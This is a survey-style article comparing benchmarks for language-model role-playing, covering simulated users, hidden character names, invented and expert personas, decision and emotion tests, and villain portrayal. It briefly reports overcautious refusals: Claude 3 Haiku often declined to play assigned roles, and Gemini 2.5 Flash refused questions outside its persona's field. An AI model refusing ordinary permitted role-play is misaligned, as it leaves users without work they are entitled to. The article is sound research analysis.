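DeepSeek V4 Pro trails GPT-5.1 by 0.37 after the better history and by 0.84 after the worse one. Because the history affects models by different amounts, a tester can't correct for it by subtracting the same amount from every model's score. Zhu, Du and colleagues also showed the judge each reply with the other history, to check whether a good history raised the scores it gave. The judge gave weak replies lower scores after the better history, so the higher scores came from what the models wrote.

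A weakness of live conversations is that the user may never ask about anything difficult. *TRACE BENCH* (Kuaishou GameMind Lab, 2026) examined 95 published conversations from MiniMax's role-play benchmark, each 102 messages long. The lab turned the characters' profiles into checklists totaling 1,112 items, and the conversations touched on only 73.74% of them. One conversation had an average judge's score of 99.5, even though the character's Mafia secrets and demon names never came up.

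TRACE Bench therefore gives its simulated user the checklist. In one case, the tested model plays Mateo Vilar, an accounting director at the port of Barcelona, and the simulated user plays a distant cousin who wants him to release a shipment before the tax is settled. The simulated user has to create situations that show whether he notices a wrong figure and keeps family out of his work, without revealing the test. An item fails permanently if he violates it once. The conversation normally ends only when every item has a verdict and supporting evidence.

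With the same model playing the character, this method covered 99.91% of the items within 65 messages and found 185 failures, compared with 24 in the original conversations. The near-perfect coverage follows from the rules of the test, so the 73.74% for ordinary conversations is more informative. The lab classes both CoSER and CharacterBox as live tests. In CharacterBox, a narrator model or an environment model responds to the character in a text-based world. The lab objects that live tests usually don't track whether each requirement of a role has come up.

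Even one fixed message can distort a live test. An early version of TRACE Bench began each conversation with a ready-made line from the character. Of the 3,955 checklist items settled in the first round, 758 were decided solely by that line, which the tested model hadn't written. The lab removed the line.

Live scores also depend on the simulated user's tactics. The lab studied the failed items, identified the approaches that had exposed the failures, and gave those approaches to the simulated user. The profiles and checklists stayed the same, but the average score for character consistency across 26 models fell from 85.0 to 76.5, and GLM-5 rose from joint eighth place to first.

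DynSess tests models in conversations that are only partly live. To compare models, Zhang, Tang and colleagues started each from a shared history of up to 50 turns, then had it talk to a simulated user for ten more. Several of the compared models had helped write these histories. Doubao-1.5-pro-character, which came first in the human ratings, also played the user. The shared histories may be one reason the ten models' average ratings are so close.

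A fixed conversation history works well for a narrow question, such as whether a model, at a given point in the story, reveals an event that happens later. Claims about long conversations need a live test, ideally one that reports which parts of the profile came up.

### Results for models from 2026

In PALATE, Zhu, Du and colleagues compared 16 models using simulated versions of five volunteers. Each simulated user is a copy of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B trained on about 800 of one volunteer's messages. The characters include Bruce Wayne and eight original ones. No model continues from another model's replies. The overall score combines the quality of single replies, the quality of whole conversations, and how well the replies suit each user. The table shows models that appear in PALATE and at least one of the other two tests.

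| Model | PALATE (0–100) | TRACE Bench (0–100) | DynSess, human ratings (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 85.1 | not tested | 3.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.8 | 94.7 | 3.24 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82.9 | 94.0 | not tested |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 79.0 | 92.8 | not tested |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78.4 | not tested | 3.21 |
| MiniMax M2-her | 62.3 | 91.0 | 2.99 |
| CoSER-70B | 54.6 | 86.0 | 2.96 |

TRACE Bench and DynSess each rank the models they share with PALATE in the same order as PALATE does. This is encouraging because the methods differ and the DynSess ratings come from people. The order at the top is less certain. In PALATE, GPT-5.4 wrote the best single replies, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best whole conversations. When two other models judged a sample of the whole conversations, their rankings correlated with GPT-5.5's at only 0.70 and 0.53.

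Gemma-4-31B, an open model, scored highest on TRACE Bench with 96.0, followed by GPT-5.5 with 95.3. The benchmark's scores are close together partly because character consistency makes up only 45% of the total. Language quality counts for 25% and reply length for 15%. Human annotators agreed with 93% of the checklist verdicts they reviewed. Since models pass about 85% of the consistency items on average, a judge that passed every item might have come fairly close to 93% agreement.

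Wang, Wang and colleagues found that CoSER-70B matched or beat GPT-4o at re-enacting scenes, but it came last in both PALATE and the DynSess ratings. One reason is its age, since it is based on Llama 3.1 from 2024. But on FURINA's English test it scored 9.5, while Llama 3.1 70B scored 12.3, so the extra training on novels seems to have made it worse there. FURINA's scenes also come from books, so the change from scenes to chat can't fully explain CoSER-70B's poor results. Some of its success on CoSER's own test probably came from training on scenes in the same format.

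### Simulated users and real ones

A language model told to act as a user tends to write too well and too patiently. Zhu, Du and colleagues tested this by showing a judge model a person's real message and a simulated one written for the same point in the conversation. The judge mistook the simulated message for the real one 18% of the time when the simulator had only a prompt, 24% when the simulator also had a description of the person, and 56% for simulators trained on that person's messages. A judge that couldn't tell the messages apart would be wrong 50% of the time.

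That is a large improvement, but the comparison covers one message at a time, in conversations that real people had already shaped. It doesn't show that a simulated user would steer a whole conversation as the person would have. All five people had also talked to characters played by the same model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, so the simulators had no examples of how the people react to other models.

Simulated users can drift too. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* reports that models playing patients, students and chat partners often contradict themselves or abandon their roles. Reinforcement learning reduced the inconsistency by more than 55%. In a role-playing test, a judge could blame the character for confusion that the simulated user caused.

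The choice of situations matters as much as the user's manner. Gusev compared PingPong's situations with the topics of real conversations from Chai, a role-playing app, and found that the situations covered topics making up 30% of the Chai data. They left out friendly small talk, relationships and school life, among other topics.

Predicting what a person will enjoy is harder still. Averaged over the five people, PALATE's personal scoring rules identified which of two replies a person had rated higher 61% of the time. Qwen3-Max ranked first of the 16 models for one person and thirteenth for another. The thirteenth place is more believable, because the rules were right 74% of the time for that person but only 54% of the time for the other, barely better than guessing. Zhu, Du and colleagues haven't yet had people rank all 16 models, which would show whether real users prefer the same models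 as the simulated ones.

PALATE's simulated users can end a conversation, because the training data includes the points at which people ended theirs. None of these benchmarks simulates a user who returns the next day and expects the character to remember the earlier conversation.

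## Invented characters, hidden names and professions

High scores for famous characters may depend heavily on what a model has memorized, so they may not carry over to characters that users invent. RoleLLaMA, for example, learned to imitate the voices of characters left out of its training but showed almost no gain in knowledge of them. *Beyond Math* (2024) raises the same concern about tests of character understanding, many of which use popular films, television shows and novels.

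### Hiding the name

In *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation*, Peng and Chen (2026) replaced the character's name with a placeholder throughout the prompt. A profile that began "Harry Potter is an orphaned boy" now described an unnamed orphaned boy. The model wrote its reply from the rest of the profile and the dialogue so far. They then put the name back so that the placeholder wouldn't affect the scoring.

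They tested three models on two benchmarks. One was CharacterEval, in which a trained judge scores replies from 1 to 5. The table shows the average of its five measures of fidelity to the character, which cover knowledge, behaviour and manner of speaking.

| Model | With the name | Name hidden | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.25 | 3.23 | −0.02 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 2.79 | −0.09 |
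| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.91 | 2.91 | +0.01 |

These averages come from Peng and Chen's full results. Their summary table shows a larger drop for Gemini, from 3.33 to 3.23, but this looks like a copying error. For one of the five measures, the table lists 3.679 instead of the 3.286 in the full results, and 3.679 is Gemini's score for a different measure, human-likeness.

Only GPT-4o had statistically significant drops, the largest being for behaviour, from 2.84 to 2.61. Peng and Chen write in their abstract that hiding names significantly degrades performance, which overstates these results.

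The other benchmark, RoleAgentBench, has 54 characters from Chinese and English scripts. GPT-4o-mini compared replies written with and without the character's name, judging each pair in both orders, and a reply had to win both times to count. Replies written with the name won more often. But the judge's instructions favour replies with more of the character's knowledge and memories, "the richer, the better". A model given the name Draco Malfoy can add memories that his profile leaves out, so these instructions directly reward recall.

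### Clues that remain

The small drops on CharacterEval could mean that the models hadn't relied much on recall, or that they still recognised the characters. An orphan who learns that he is a wizard and goes to Hogwarts is recognisable as Harry Potter under any name. Peng and Chen acknowledge that the names of other characters, nicknames and well-known traits can all reveal who a character is. In their example, Professor McGonagall asks Malfoy about his first flying lesson. Although Malfoy's name is hidden, the model still talks about Longbottom's Remembrall and calls Potter a "mudblood-loving Gryffindor".

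The effect of recall could therefore be larger than the drops. It could also be smaller, since replacing a person's name with a placeholder makes the prompt odd, which may itself hurt the reply. Giving Malfoy an ordinary invented name would avoid that problem, and asking the model to guess who he is would show whether the new name had hidden his identity.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DMT-RoleBench*, ran nearly the opposite experiment. They gave models a detailed profile, a brief overview, or only the name of the role. Doubao-Pro and ErnieBot 4.0, two Chinese models, did about equally well with all three. The GPT models, GLM-4 and Qwen2-72B did clearly worse without the detailed profile. The comparison is rough because not every role had all three versions of the prompt. Yuan and colleagues give this as the reason GPT-4 did slightly better with only a name than with an overview.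 If a model plays the Monkey King equally well with and without a profile, its score is very weak evidence of how it would use the profile of an unfamiliar character.

### Adding a personality type

With the names still hidden, Peng and Chen tried adding a personality type from the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, a questionnaire that sorts people into 16 types. Malfoy, for instance, was classified as INTJ (introverted, intuitive, thinking and judging). They obtained the types in three ways: the model answered the questionnaire's 60 questions in character, Gemini inferred a type from the model's free answers in an interview, or Peng and Chen looked up the type on the Personality Database, a website where fans vote. The next table shows CharacterEval's fidelity scores for the 43 characters listed on that site.

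| Model | No type | From the questionnaire | From the interview | From fans' votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.25 | 3.28 | 3.26 | 3.29 |
| GPT-4o | 2.80 | 2.98 | 2.96 | 2.88 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.90 | 2.89 | 2.88 | 2.89 |

On this measure, personality information clearly helped GPT-4o, made little difference to Gemini and didn't help Llama, although Peng and Chen conclude that it consistently improves role-playing. The results on RoleAgentBench, which also include a test with the Big Five personality traits, were similarly uneven. In Peng and Chen's chart, Gemini's replies with personality information won 32% to 46% of comparisons and lost 27% to 32%. Llama's won 20% to 24% and lost 16% to 25%, and the rest were ties.

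Most of GPT-4o's gain came from two measures. With a type from the questionnaire, its score for behaviour rose from 2.54 to 3.34 and its score for varied expression from 2.02 to 2.94, while fluency and empathy fell slightly. These increases may largely come from added stage directions. In the Malfoy example, he scoffs and crosses his arms only in the reply with a personality type. A type that the model worked out from the profile also adds little information, so it probably helps by prompting the model to act on what it already has. Deliberately giving characters the wrong type would show whether the type itself matters.

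Two psychology graduate students who knew the Harry Potter books also preferred the replies with personality information, though their agreement was only fair to moderate (0.31 and 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The students didn't compare named characters with anonymous ones, so the evidence on hiding names comes entirely from judge models.

### Famous and invented characters with similar profiles

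A tester can also avoid recall by inventing the characters, but then any difference in scores between invented and famous characters might be due to their profiles, which are usually much richer for famous ones. In *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026) addressed this by building both kinds of profile the same way. For 109 well-known characters from 34 films, dramas and animated works, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarise fan-written encyclopedia pages into a form with 28 fields. For 102 invented characters, they combined traits at random, discarded combinations that didn't make sense, and had another model write stories about the rest. Claude then summarised those stories into the same form. Profiles in both groups averaged roughly 550 to 620 words and 135 to 160 separate facts.

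Jun and colleagues also rewrote every profile as continuous text to see whether the labelled fields made a difference. GPT-4o rated each character's morality from 1 to 10, and a score of 5 or less counted as immoral, which split the 211 characters almost evenly.

Five open models played the characters in two tests, both judged by GPT-4o. The first was the interview introduced in *PersonaGym* (Samuel, Zou and colleagues, 2024), which scores single answers from 1 to 5. The second used CoSER's simulated scenes, where most of the models' averages fell between 20 and 45. The table shows the range of differences across the five models.

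| Change in the profile | Effect on PersonaGym score | Effect on CoSER score |
|---|---|---|
| Invented instead of well known | −0.07 to +0.01 | +1.7 to +4.5 |
| Continuous text instead of labelled fields | −0.07 to +0.01 | −2.5 to +1.5 |
| Immoral instead of moral | −0.35 to −0.20 | −9.2 to −5.9 |

A character's fame hardly affected the scores. Invented characters even scored slightly higher in the CoSER scenes, although the difference was statistically significant for only one model. They may be slightly easier for a language model to play because language models wrote them.

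This seems to conflict with what Peng and Chen found for GPT-4o, perhaps because the two studies used different tasks. CharacterEval's dialogues come from existing novels and scripts, so remembering the original can help. Jun and colleagues used new scenes written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, so models had no original dialogue to remember. Their profiles were also detailed, and they caution that familiarity could matter more when the profile is sparse. Recall is probably a serious problem for tests that give little more than a name and reward extra facts, but a minor one for tests that supply a full profile and use new situations.

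Immorality was the only property that lowered scores for every model on both tests. To check whether some other difference between the characters was the cause, Jun and colleagues rewrote profiles and retested two of the models. Making moral characters immoral lowered CoSER scores by 20 to 22 points, but making immoral characters moral raised them by only 2 to 3. The two effects should be about the same size if only morality changed, so the rewriting itself probably lowered scores too, perhaps by making profiles inconsistent. If it lowered them equally in both directions, morality would account for about 11 to 13 points.

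Part of the gap comes from training. Jun and colleagues compared versions of OLMo 3.1 32B from before and after the stage that trains a model to write replies people prefer. The gap in overall CoSER scores grew from 4.5 to 7.6 points. Scores for fidelity to the profile rose slightly for moral characters, from 15.9 to 16.7, but fell for immoral ones, from 13.4 to 7.0.

Jun and colleagues recovered much of this fidelity in two other models without retraining them. Before choosing each word, a model gives every candidate a number, and higher numbers make a word more likely. The method runs the model twice, once with the full profile and once with the immoral fields removed, and combines the numbers:

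z = z_full + (z_full − z_reduced)

A sneering word that gets 3 with the full profile and 1 with the reduced one ends up at 5, while a word that gets 3 both times stays at 3. The fidelity score for immoral characters rose from 6.4 to 14.4 for Qwen3-8B and from 15.8 to 24.4 for Mistral Small. The models could evidently make more use of the profile than their ordinary scores suggested. The result also counts against the idea that GPT-4o was simply marking down nasty characters, because these characters had become nastier. (How well models play villains is otherwise a subject of its own.)

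Jun and colleagues invented people with fairly dramatic lives. *PersonaArena* (2026) instead uses 1,000 profiles describing the jobs, traits and experiences of ordinary people. The tested model plays the main character and Qwen3-32B plays everyone else, so a weak model isn't also paired with weak partners, as it is in CoSER. But each run uses only ten profiles, so the ranking may depend on which ten are chosen.

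### How a doctor should sound

A profession has no single correct voice. A surgeon briefing colleagues talks quite differently from a village doctor calming a frightened child. A tester who scores the voice has to decide what doctors sound like, and will probably reward a stereotype.

Yuan and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing measures for each type of role. Their benchmark, DMT-RoleBench, covers fictional characters, historical figures, professions, companions, practical assistants and characters in games. It scores personality and speaking style for fictional characters, historical figures and companions, but not for professions. A model playing a doctor is scored on how well it follows its instructions, whether its knowledge is accurate, whether it makes things up, and general qualities of conversation such as coherence and variety.

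GPT-4 Turbo acts as an interviewer, and a trained judge marks each reply as good or bad on each measure. For most measures, one bad reply makes all later replies count as bad, on the grounds that a real user would probably leave. The score for a conversation of T rounds is

score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_T) / T

where each s is 1 if every reply up to that round was good, and 0 otherwise. A doctor who gives wrong information for the first time in the fourth of five rounds scores 3/5, or 0.6. One who does so in the second round scores 0.2, even if the other four replies are flawless. This is a reasonable way to treat bad medical advice, but harsh on a single clumsy sentence.

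The models generally did well at professions, which Yuan and colleagues explain by saying that these roles mostly test knowledge, reasoning and language skills. The choice of measures may also have helped, since they didn't cover whether a model playing a doctor sounded like one. Comparing scores across types of role therefore doesn't show which type is harder to play.

PersonaGym scores how well models play 200 roles written by GPT-4o. Each role combines a profession with details such as age and home, for example a 36-year-old environmental lawyer from Australia. For each role, GPT-4o also picks suitable settings from a list of 150, such as a wedding or a conference, and writes ten questions for each of five tasks, which makes 10,000 questions in total. The tasks cover what the person would do in a situation, how they would justify an action, how they talk, whether they stick to the facts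 of their profile, and whether they avoid toxic replies to provocative questions.

Samuel and colleagues have two judge models, GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, score each answer from 1 to 5, then average the two scores. The judges get written criteria and five sample answers, one for each possible score, instead of a reference answer. A language model writes these samples separately for every question, so the standard for how a lawyer should sound, for example, comes largely from a language model.

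The table shows seven of the ten models. The last column is the average of the four tasks other than avoiding toxicity.

| Model | Speaking style | Consistency with the profile | Avoiding toxicity | Overall | Overall without toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 4.14 | 4.70 | 4.96 | 4.51 | 4.41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.98 | 4.81 | 4.88 | 4.51 | 4.42 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.10 | 4.67 | 4.96 | 4.49 | 4.37 |
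| Llama-3-8B | 3.97 | 4.77 | 4.74 | 4.49 | 4.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.26 | 4.66 | 4.74 | 4.48 | 4.42 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.63 | 4.70 | 4.96 | 4.38 | 4.23 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 3.04 | 3.47 | 4.94 | 3.64 | 3.32 |

Speaking style was the hardest task for most models. Claude 3 Haiku came last overall because it often refused to play a role, responding that it was an AI and had no personal experience. It still got nearly full marks for avoiding toxicity, which suggests that this task measures little of a model's role-playing ability.

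Samuel and colleagues stress that GPT-4.1 only tied with Llama-3-8B, a much smaller and older model, and conclude that larger, more capable models aren't necessarily better at role-playing. Without the toxicity scores, Llama-3-8B would come first. But the top five models are within 0.03 points of one another overall, so the test may be too easy to separate them. One of the judges also belongs to the same family as Llama-3-8B and may score its style more highly, though the larger Llama-3.3-70B scored only 4.36.

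Five annotators who used the same criteria and sample answers as the judges mostly agreed with them. Their overall scores had an average correlation of 0.75 with the judges' across three models. The judges did badly on a 22-year-old London writer describing a work of art, giving the three models 4.0 to 4.5 when people gave them 2 to 3. Samuel and colleagues side with the people, because only one reply used any British expressions and none had the sophisticated language they expected of a writer. But plenty of young London writers talk plainly, so even the human ratings depend on an idea of how writers ought to sound. The scores for the Australian lawyer have the same problem. The highest-scoring reply was set in a courtroom and probably did well because it mentioned indigenous peoples and used Australian colloquialisms, which mark the speaker's nationality more than her profession.

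*Beyond Recall* (2026), which proposes a rival test, argues that PersonaGym measures how a person comes across but not how they think. A model can imitate someone's voice without predicting their decisions, or the reverse. PersonaGym includes questions about what the person would do, but its judges look for what is logically expected of such a person, and a real individual often does something else.

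### Expert roles and correct answers

None of PersonaGym's five tasks tests whether a model playing a lawyer gets the law right. Yet many users give a model a profession because they hope for better answers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all recommended such prompts.

*Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested the advice on six models from OpenAI and Google. The questions, all with known answers, were 198 doctoral-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry from the GPQA Diamond test and 300 in engineering, law and chemistry from the MMLU-Pro test. Each model answered every question 25 times under each prompt. Some prompts cast the model as a world-class expert in a field, and others as a layperson, a young child or a toddler.

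No expert role reliably improved accuracy on the science questions, even when the expert's field matched the question. On MMLU-Pro, the roles significantly improved the accuracy of only one of the six models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which gained about 9 percentage points as an engineering expert. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained about 10 points on the science questions as a young child who "sometimes mixes things up", so such isolated gains probably have little to do with expertise. Lennart Meincke, one of the researchers, says in Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert* that people expected roles to help a lot when language models were new, but "it matters less today".

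Basil and colleagues measured accuracy, but some of their results look different when judged as role-playing. One of their prompts assigns the role of a four-year-old toddler who thinks the moon is made of cheese. A model that plays her well should fail doctoral-level chemistry, but on the science questions they report that the role significantly lowered accuracy only for o4-mini and GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to answer questions outside its assigned field in more than 10 of 25 attempts on average. These refusals are a nuisance for the user, but they are in character for an economist asked about quantum physics.

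In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) found that expert roles lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 71.6% without a role to 68.0% with a short expert prompt and 66.3% with a long one. Basil and colleagues mostly found no change, perhaps because they tested different models with different prompts. Neither study supports using an expert role to improve factual accuracy.

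Hu and colleagues also used MT-Bench, in which a judge model scores written answers out of 10. A long expert prompt raised scores in five of eight categories (by 0.60 in science and technology) and lowered them in the other three (by 0.65 in coding). They attribute the gain in science to a more structured format, which the judge scores higher, rather than to added knowledge. In one writing task, an email to a supervisor scored 7 without the expert prompt and 9 with it, when the model played a writing expert and added a subject line and a numbered list of points for feedback.

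In their mathematics example, a model without a role correctly gave the probability of rolling at least 3 with two dice as 35/36, since only a double one totals less than 3. Given the role of a mathematics expert, the same model counted nine outcomes with a total below 3, and its score fell from 9 to 1.5. The judge caught this mistake, but it might miss one in a field where it can't answer the question correctly itself.

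A test of professions should therefore score manner and factual accuracy separately, checking the facts against an answer key. It should also ask the same questions without the role, to show whether playing a doctor, for example, changes the medical answers. *Know Thyself* (2025) does part of this by testing the domain knowledge of models in roles related to air travel, gaming and fitness. GPT-4o and Llama did about equally well, but both failed some basic consistency checks when the researchers altered the inputs.

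## Choices, emotions and moral character

In Victor Hugo's *Les Misérables*, the former convict Jean Valjean is living as a respected mayor under a false name when he learns that a court is about to convict another man in his place. Suppose a model playing Valjean replies: "A bishop once bought my soul with his silver, and I have tried to deserve it. But this whole town eats because of my factory. Let the judges at Arras settle the matter." The reply has the facts right, and its solemn manner suits Valjean. But in the novel he travels to Arras and gives himself up. A test of style or knowledge could give this reply full marks even though the model gets the most important decision of Valjean's life wrong.

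In their 2026 survey, Wang, Chen and Xiao treat whether a simulated character's decisions fit its personality as the core criterion for judging it. The main difficulty is finding a correct answer to compare each decision with.

### Choices from novels

*Character is Destiny* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,462 multiple-choice questions built from 388 novels. The model gets material from the story up to a character's decision, then picks one of four options. The correct answer is what the character does in the book. In one question, Valjean can keep silent, persuade the accused man to run away, reveal the truth in court, or look for legal loopholes.

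Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the character descriptions, chapter summaries and analyses that literary experts had written for SuperSummary, a study-guide website. GPT-4 picked out the characters' decisions and the motives behind them, then wrote wrong options that would be plausible for someone else. Ten students removed the weak questions.

The text before a decision was usually too long for the models of the time, so Xu and colleagues condensed it into a description of the character and a few retrieved passages. Their method, CHARMAP, first finds the episodes in the description that are relevant to the decision, then searches the book for those episodes. The table shows GPT-4's results. Guessing would score 25%.

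| What GPT-4 received | Correct choices (%) |
|---|---|
| Retrieved passages only | 35.7 |
| An expert's description only | 55.2 |
| Both | 62.9 |
| Both, using CHARMAP | 68.0 |
| Both, using CHARMAP, plus the character's motive | 96.9 |

These scores are now out of date, but the comparison with people is still useful. Human readers chose correctly 92% of the time after reading the whole text up to the decision. When they got the same CHARMAP profiles as GPT-4, they scored 74.8% to its 68.1%, so much of their original lead came from information the profiles left out. Models couldn't yet close the gap by reading more, since Claude 3.5 scored 64.8% with the long text and 67.1% with a profile. The human figures come from only three students and six novels.

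Xu and colleagues tried to keep models from relying on memory of the plot by excluding very popular books and replacing names with placeholders. GPT-4 did about as well on books with few reviews as on books published after its training, and clearly better on books with more than 5,000 reviews. This supports excluding popular books, although two of their printed examples come from the well-known *Les Misérables* and *The Godfather*. In *ACTOR*, a newer test that also offers four possible actions, the prompt tells the model not to use prior knowledge of the novel, but hiding names or choosing recent books is probably safer.

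The choice a character makes in the book is a firmer answer than most, but the character could believably have chosen differently. Hugo's Valjean agonises for a whole chapter before the journey to Arras, and at one point he resolves to stay silent. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that novelists sometimes write illogical choices. They also found lower accuracy on crime and mystery novels than on romance, fantasy and science fiction, possibly because characters in crime stories more often behave abnormally.

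The questions can also contain mistakes. In the question about Valjean, he has already adopted the orphan Cosette, but in the novel he hasn't met her at that point. This changes the dilemma, because a child who depends on him would be a strong reason to keep silent.

The test is still used. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* trains models on part of its data and evaluates them on 600 of its questions. To build better profiles, Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Character Logic from Storyline as Codified Decision Trees*, use a program to extract rules about what a character does in a given kind of scene, check them against the story, and split those that are too general. These rules led to better results than human-written profiles for 85 characters from 16 works. However, they record a character's habits, so they will probably help least when a character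 does something new.

### Personality questionnaires as interviews

A personality test doesn't need a plot, so a tester can give every character the same test. The simplest version has the character rate statements about itself from 1 to 5. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *InCharacter*, object that the ratings may not match how the character behaves. In their example, a model playing Zhongli from *Genshin Impact* strongly disagrees that he values artistic experiences, but when asked an ordinary question about art, he talks about how it transcends reality.

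They therefore turned the statements into interview questions and put each one to the character in a separate conversation. A second model scored the character's personality from the answers. They hid the character's name from this model so that it couldn't rely on what it had learned about the character in training.

Wang, Xiao and colleagues took the correct answers from the Personality Database, the fan-voting site that Peng and Chen also used. They counted a trait as present if more than 60% of voters said the character had it, and as absent if fewer than 40% did. They ignored traits in between, where fans disagree most. The table shows results for 32 characters, all played by GPT-3.5, with GPT-4 as the interviewer. The Big Five test measures five broad traits, and 16Personalities is based on the Myers-Briggs types. Guessing would get about half of the individual traits right.

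| Method and source of the correct answers | Big Five (%) | 16Personalities (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Character rates itself, fans' votes | 63.3 | 65.6 |
| Interview, fans' votes | 76.6 | 80.7 |
| Interview, invited annotators | 67.5 | 73.6 |
| Interview, fans' votes, every trait of a character right | 31.2 | 44.8 |

The main accuracy figure from this work, 80.7%, was measured against the fans' votes. Against the judgments of annotators who knew the characters, accuracy was 7 to 9 points lower. Wang, Xiao and colleagues explain that the votes are more accurate because many more people contributed. That is possible, but GPT-3.5 may also have learned the fans' consensus from the internet, in which case it was partly repeating the answers it was scored against.

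The annotators weren't fully independent of the fans either. Wang, Xiao and colleagues compared the annotators' judgments with the fans' labels, asked those with one or two differences to explain them, and replaced those with more. Agreement among the remaining annotators averaged 0.61 across the study's 14 questionnaires, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It would probably have been lower without the screening.

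Characters on Character.AI scored only 52% and 53% on the two tests when GPT-3.5 was the interviewer. They agreed with about two thirds of the Big Five questions, whatever the character was like. Users may find this tendency to agree pleasant, but it shows up quickly in a questionnaire.

Even an accurate personality label is little help in predicting a particular decision. Valjean is conscientious and kind whether he saves the accused man or stays to look after his town. A single label also can't reflect changes in a character, as Wang, Xiao and colleagues concede with the example of James Bond. *ArcANE* tests decisions at different phases of a story, and its comparison of benchmarks lists InCharacter as measuring only traits.

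### Emotions in a sitcom

Characters also differ in how they react from one line to the next. *EmoCharacter* (Feng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tests these reactions with scripts from the sitcom *Friends*, in which human annotators had labelled every line as neutral, joyful, surprised, angry, disgusted, afraid or sad. The model receives the conversation so far with its labels, writes the character's next line, and names the emotion behind it. The named emotion is correct if it matches the label on the original line.

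Some mistakes are worse than others, so a wrong emotion can earn partial credit. Feng, Xie and colleagues place each emotion in a space with three dimensions: how pleasant it is, how much arousal it involves, and how much in control the person feels. If i is the correct emotion and j is the model's, the credit is

credit(i, j) = e^(−2d(i, j)) / Σ e^(−2d(i, k))

Here d is the distance between two emotions, and the sum covers every emotion k except i. If Ross is angry in the script, a model gets a credit of 0.42 for making him disgusted, 0.15 for neutral and 0.05 for joyful. These credits adjust the weighted F1 score, a standard accuracy measure, to give an emotional consistency score between 0 and 1.

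GPT-4o scored 0.484 when it was given no information about the character beyond the dialogue, but 0.422 with RoleLLM's role prompt and 0.423 with ChatHaruhi's. Most of the other models also did worse with a role prompt. The models tended to choose neutral, joyful and surprised reactions over negative ones, and usually made the six friends more different from one another than they are in the script. Feng, Xie and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences makes models too positive, or that the profiles emphasise good qualities.

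A prompt can bring a model's lines closer to the script and still make the character's emotional reactions less accurate. With RoleLLM's prompt, the similarity in meaning between GPT-3.5's lines and the originals rose slightly, from 0.208 to 0.230, but its emotional consistency fell from 0.44 to 0.40. When the researchers told the model the correct emotion in advance, the similarity rose to 0.289.

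However, the scores are low enough to call for caution. About 45% of the lines in the single-turn dataset are neutral, so a program that labelled everything neutral would get a weighted F1 score of about 0.27 before any partial credit, close to the 0.283 that GPT-4o got with ChatHaruhi's prompt. As is common with reference answers, more than one label can also be plausible. Chandler, the group's joker, could believably answer bad news with either a wisecrack or real alarm.

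Fine-tuning on real dialogue raised Llama-3-8B's score from 0.408 to 0.499, above GPT-4o's, although its characters became too similar. A later method, *MECoT* (2025), reached 93.3% emotional accuracy, but on its own dataset, so that figure isn't comparable with the earlier scores.

### Answers decided by vote

*Role-Playing Evaluation for Large Language Models* (El Boudouri, Nuninger and colleagues, 2025) presents RPEval, a benchmark that uses characters and situations written by GPT-4o. Because invented characters have no script to check answers against, people voted on the expected responses. One character, Amy, longs to get married and hears that a friend is engaged. The expected emotion is jealousy, although she is expected to congratulate her friend warmly. Other situations require a yes-or-no decision, either practical or moral. For example, a model playing a detective who plants evidence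 to win cases should answer according to the detective's ethics rather than its own.

Anonymous volunteers gave 48,687 answers in February 2025. El Boudouri and colleagues dropped situations with fewer than three answers. They kept an emotion if it got more than 55% of the votes, and a yes-or-no answer if it got more than 70%. That left 9,018 of 18,850 situations, including 241 tests of staying in character, which needed no votes.

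The 70% threshold is easy to meet by chance with so few voters. A typical situation had about five votes, so four matching votes were enough. If five people answered by tossing coins, at least four would agree 37.5% of the time. Some of the correct answers may therefore reflect luck more than a shared view of the character.

One printed example shows how much room there is for disagreement. Almhil, an elf trained as a smith, became an adventurer to escape punishment. Someone mentions that the Royal Armory needs smiths. The expected answer is yes, but a fugitive might have good reason to stay away.

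| Model | Emotions (%) | Decisions and morals (%) | Staying in character (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.0 | 71.4 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 53.1 | 73.9 | 59.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 40.3 | 29.6 | 48.1 |

GPT-4o usually made the decision that voters expected, but it almost always failed to stay in character. When it was playing a Russian monk in 1125 and was asked who directed the film *Inception*, it said the matter was far beyond his time, then named Christopher Nolan. Llama's score of 29.6% is well below the 50% that guessing would give on yes-or-no questions, so the model may often have failed to give a clear answer.

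### Playing villains

Developers train chatbots to be honest and kind, which could make them poor at playing people who are neither. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, tested this with 800 characters in scenes from CoSER's novels. Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the characters into four moral levels, and each level has 200 characters in the test. A judge model looks for inconsistencies with the character's traits and gives each a severity from 1 to 5. The score is

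S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1M + 0.15T

D is the sum of the severities, M is the highest single severity, and T is the number of turns in which the character speaks. The last term compensates characters who speak more, since they have more chances to go wrong.

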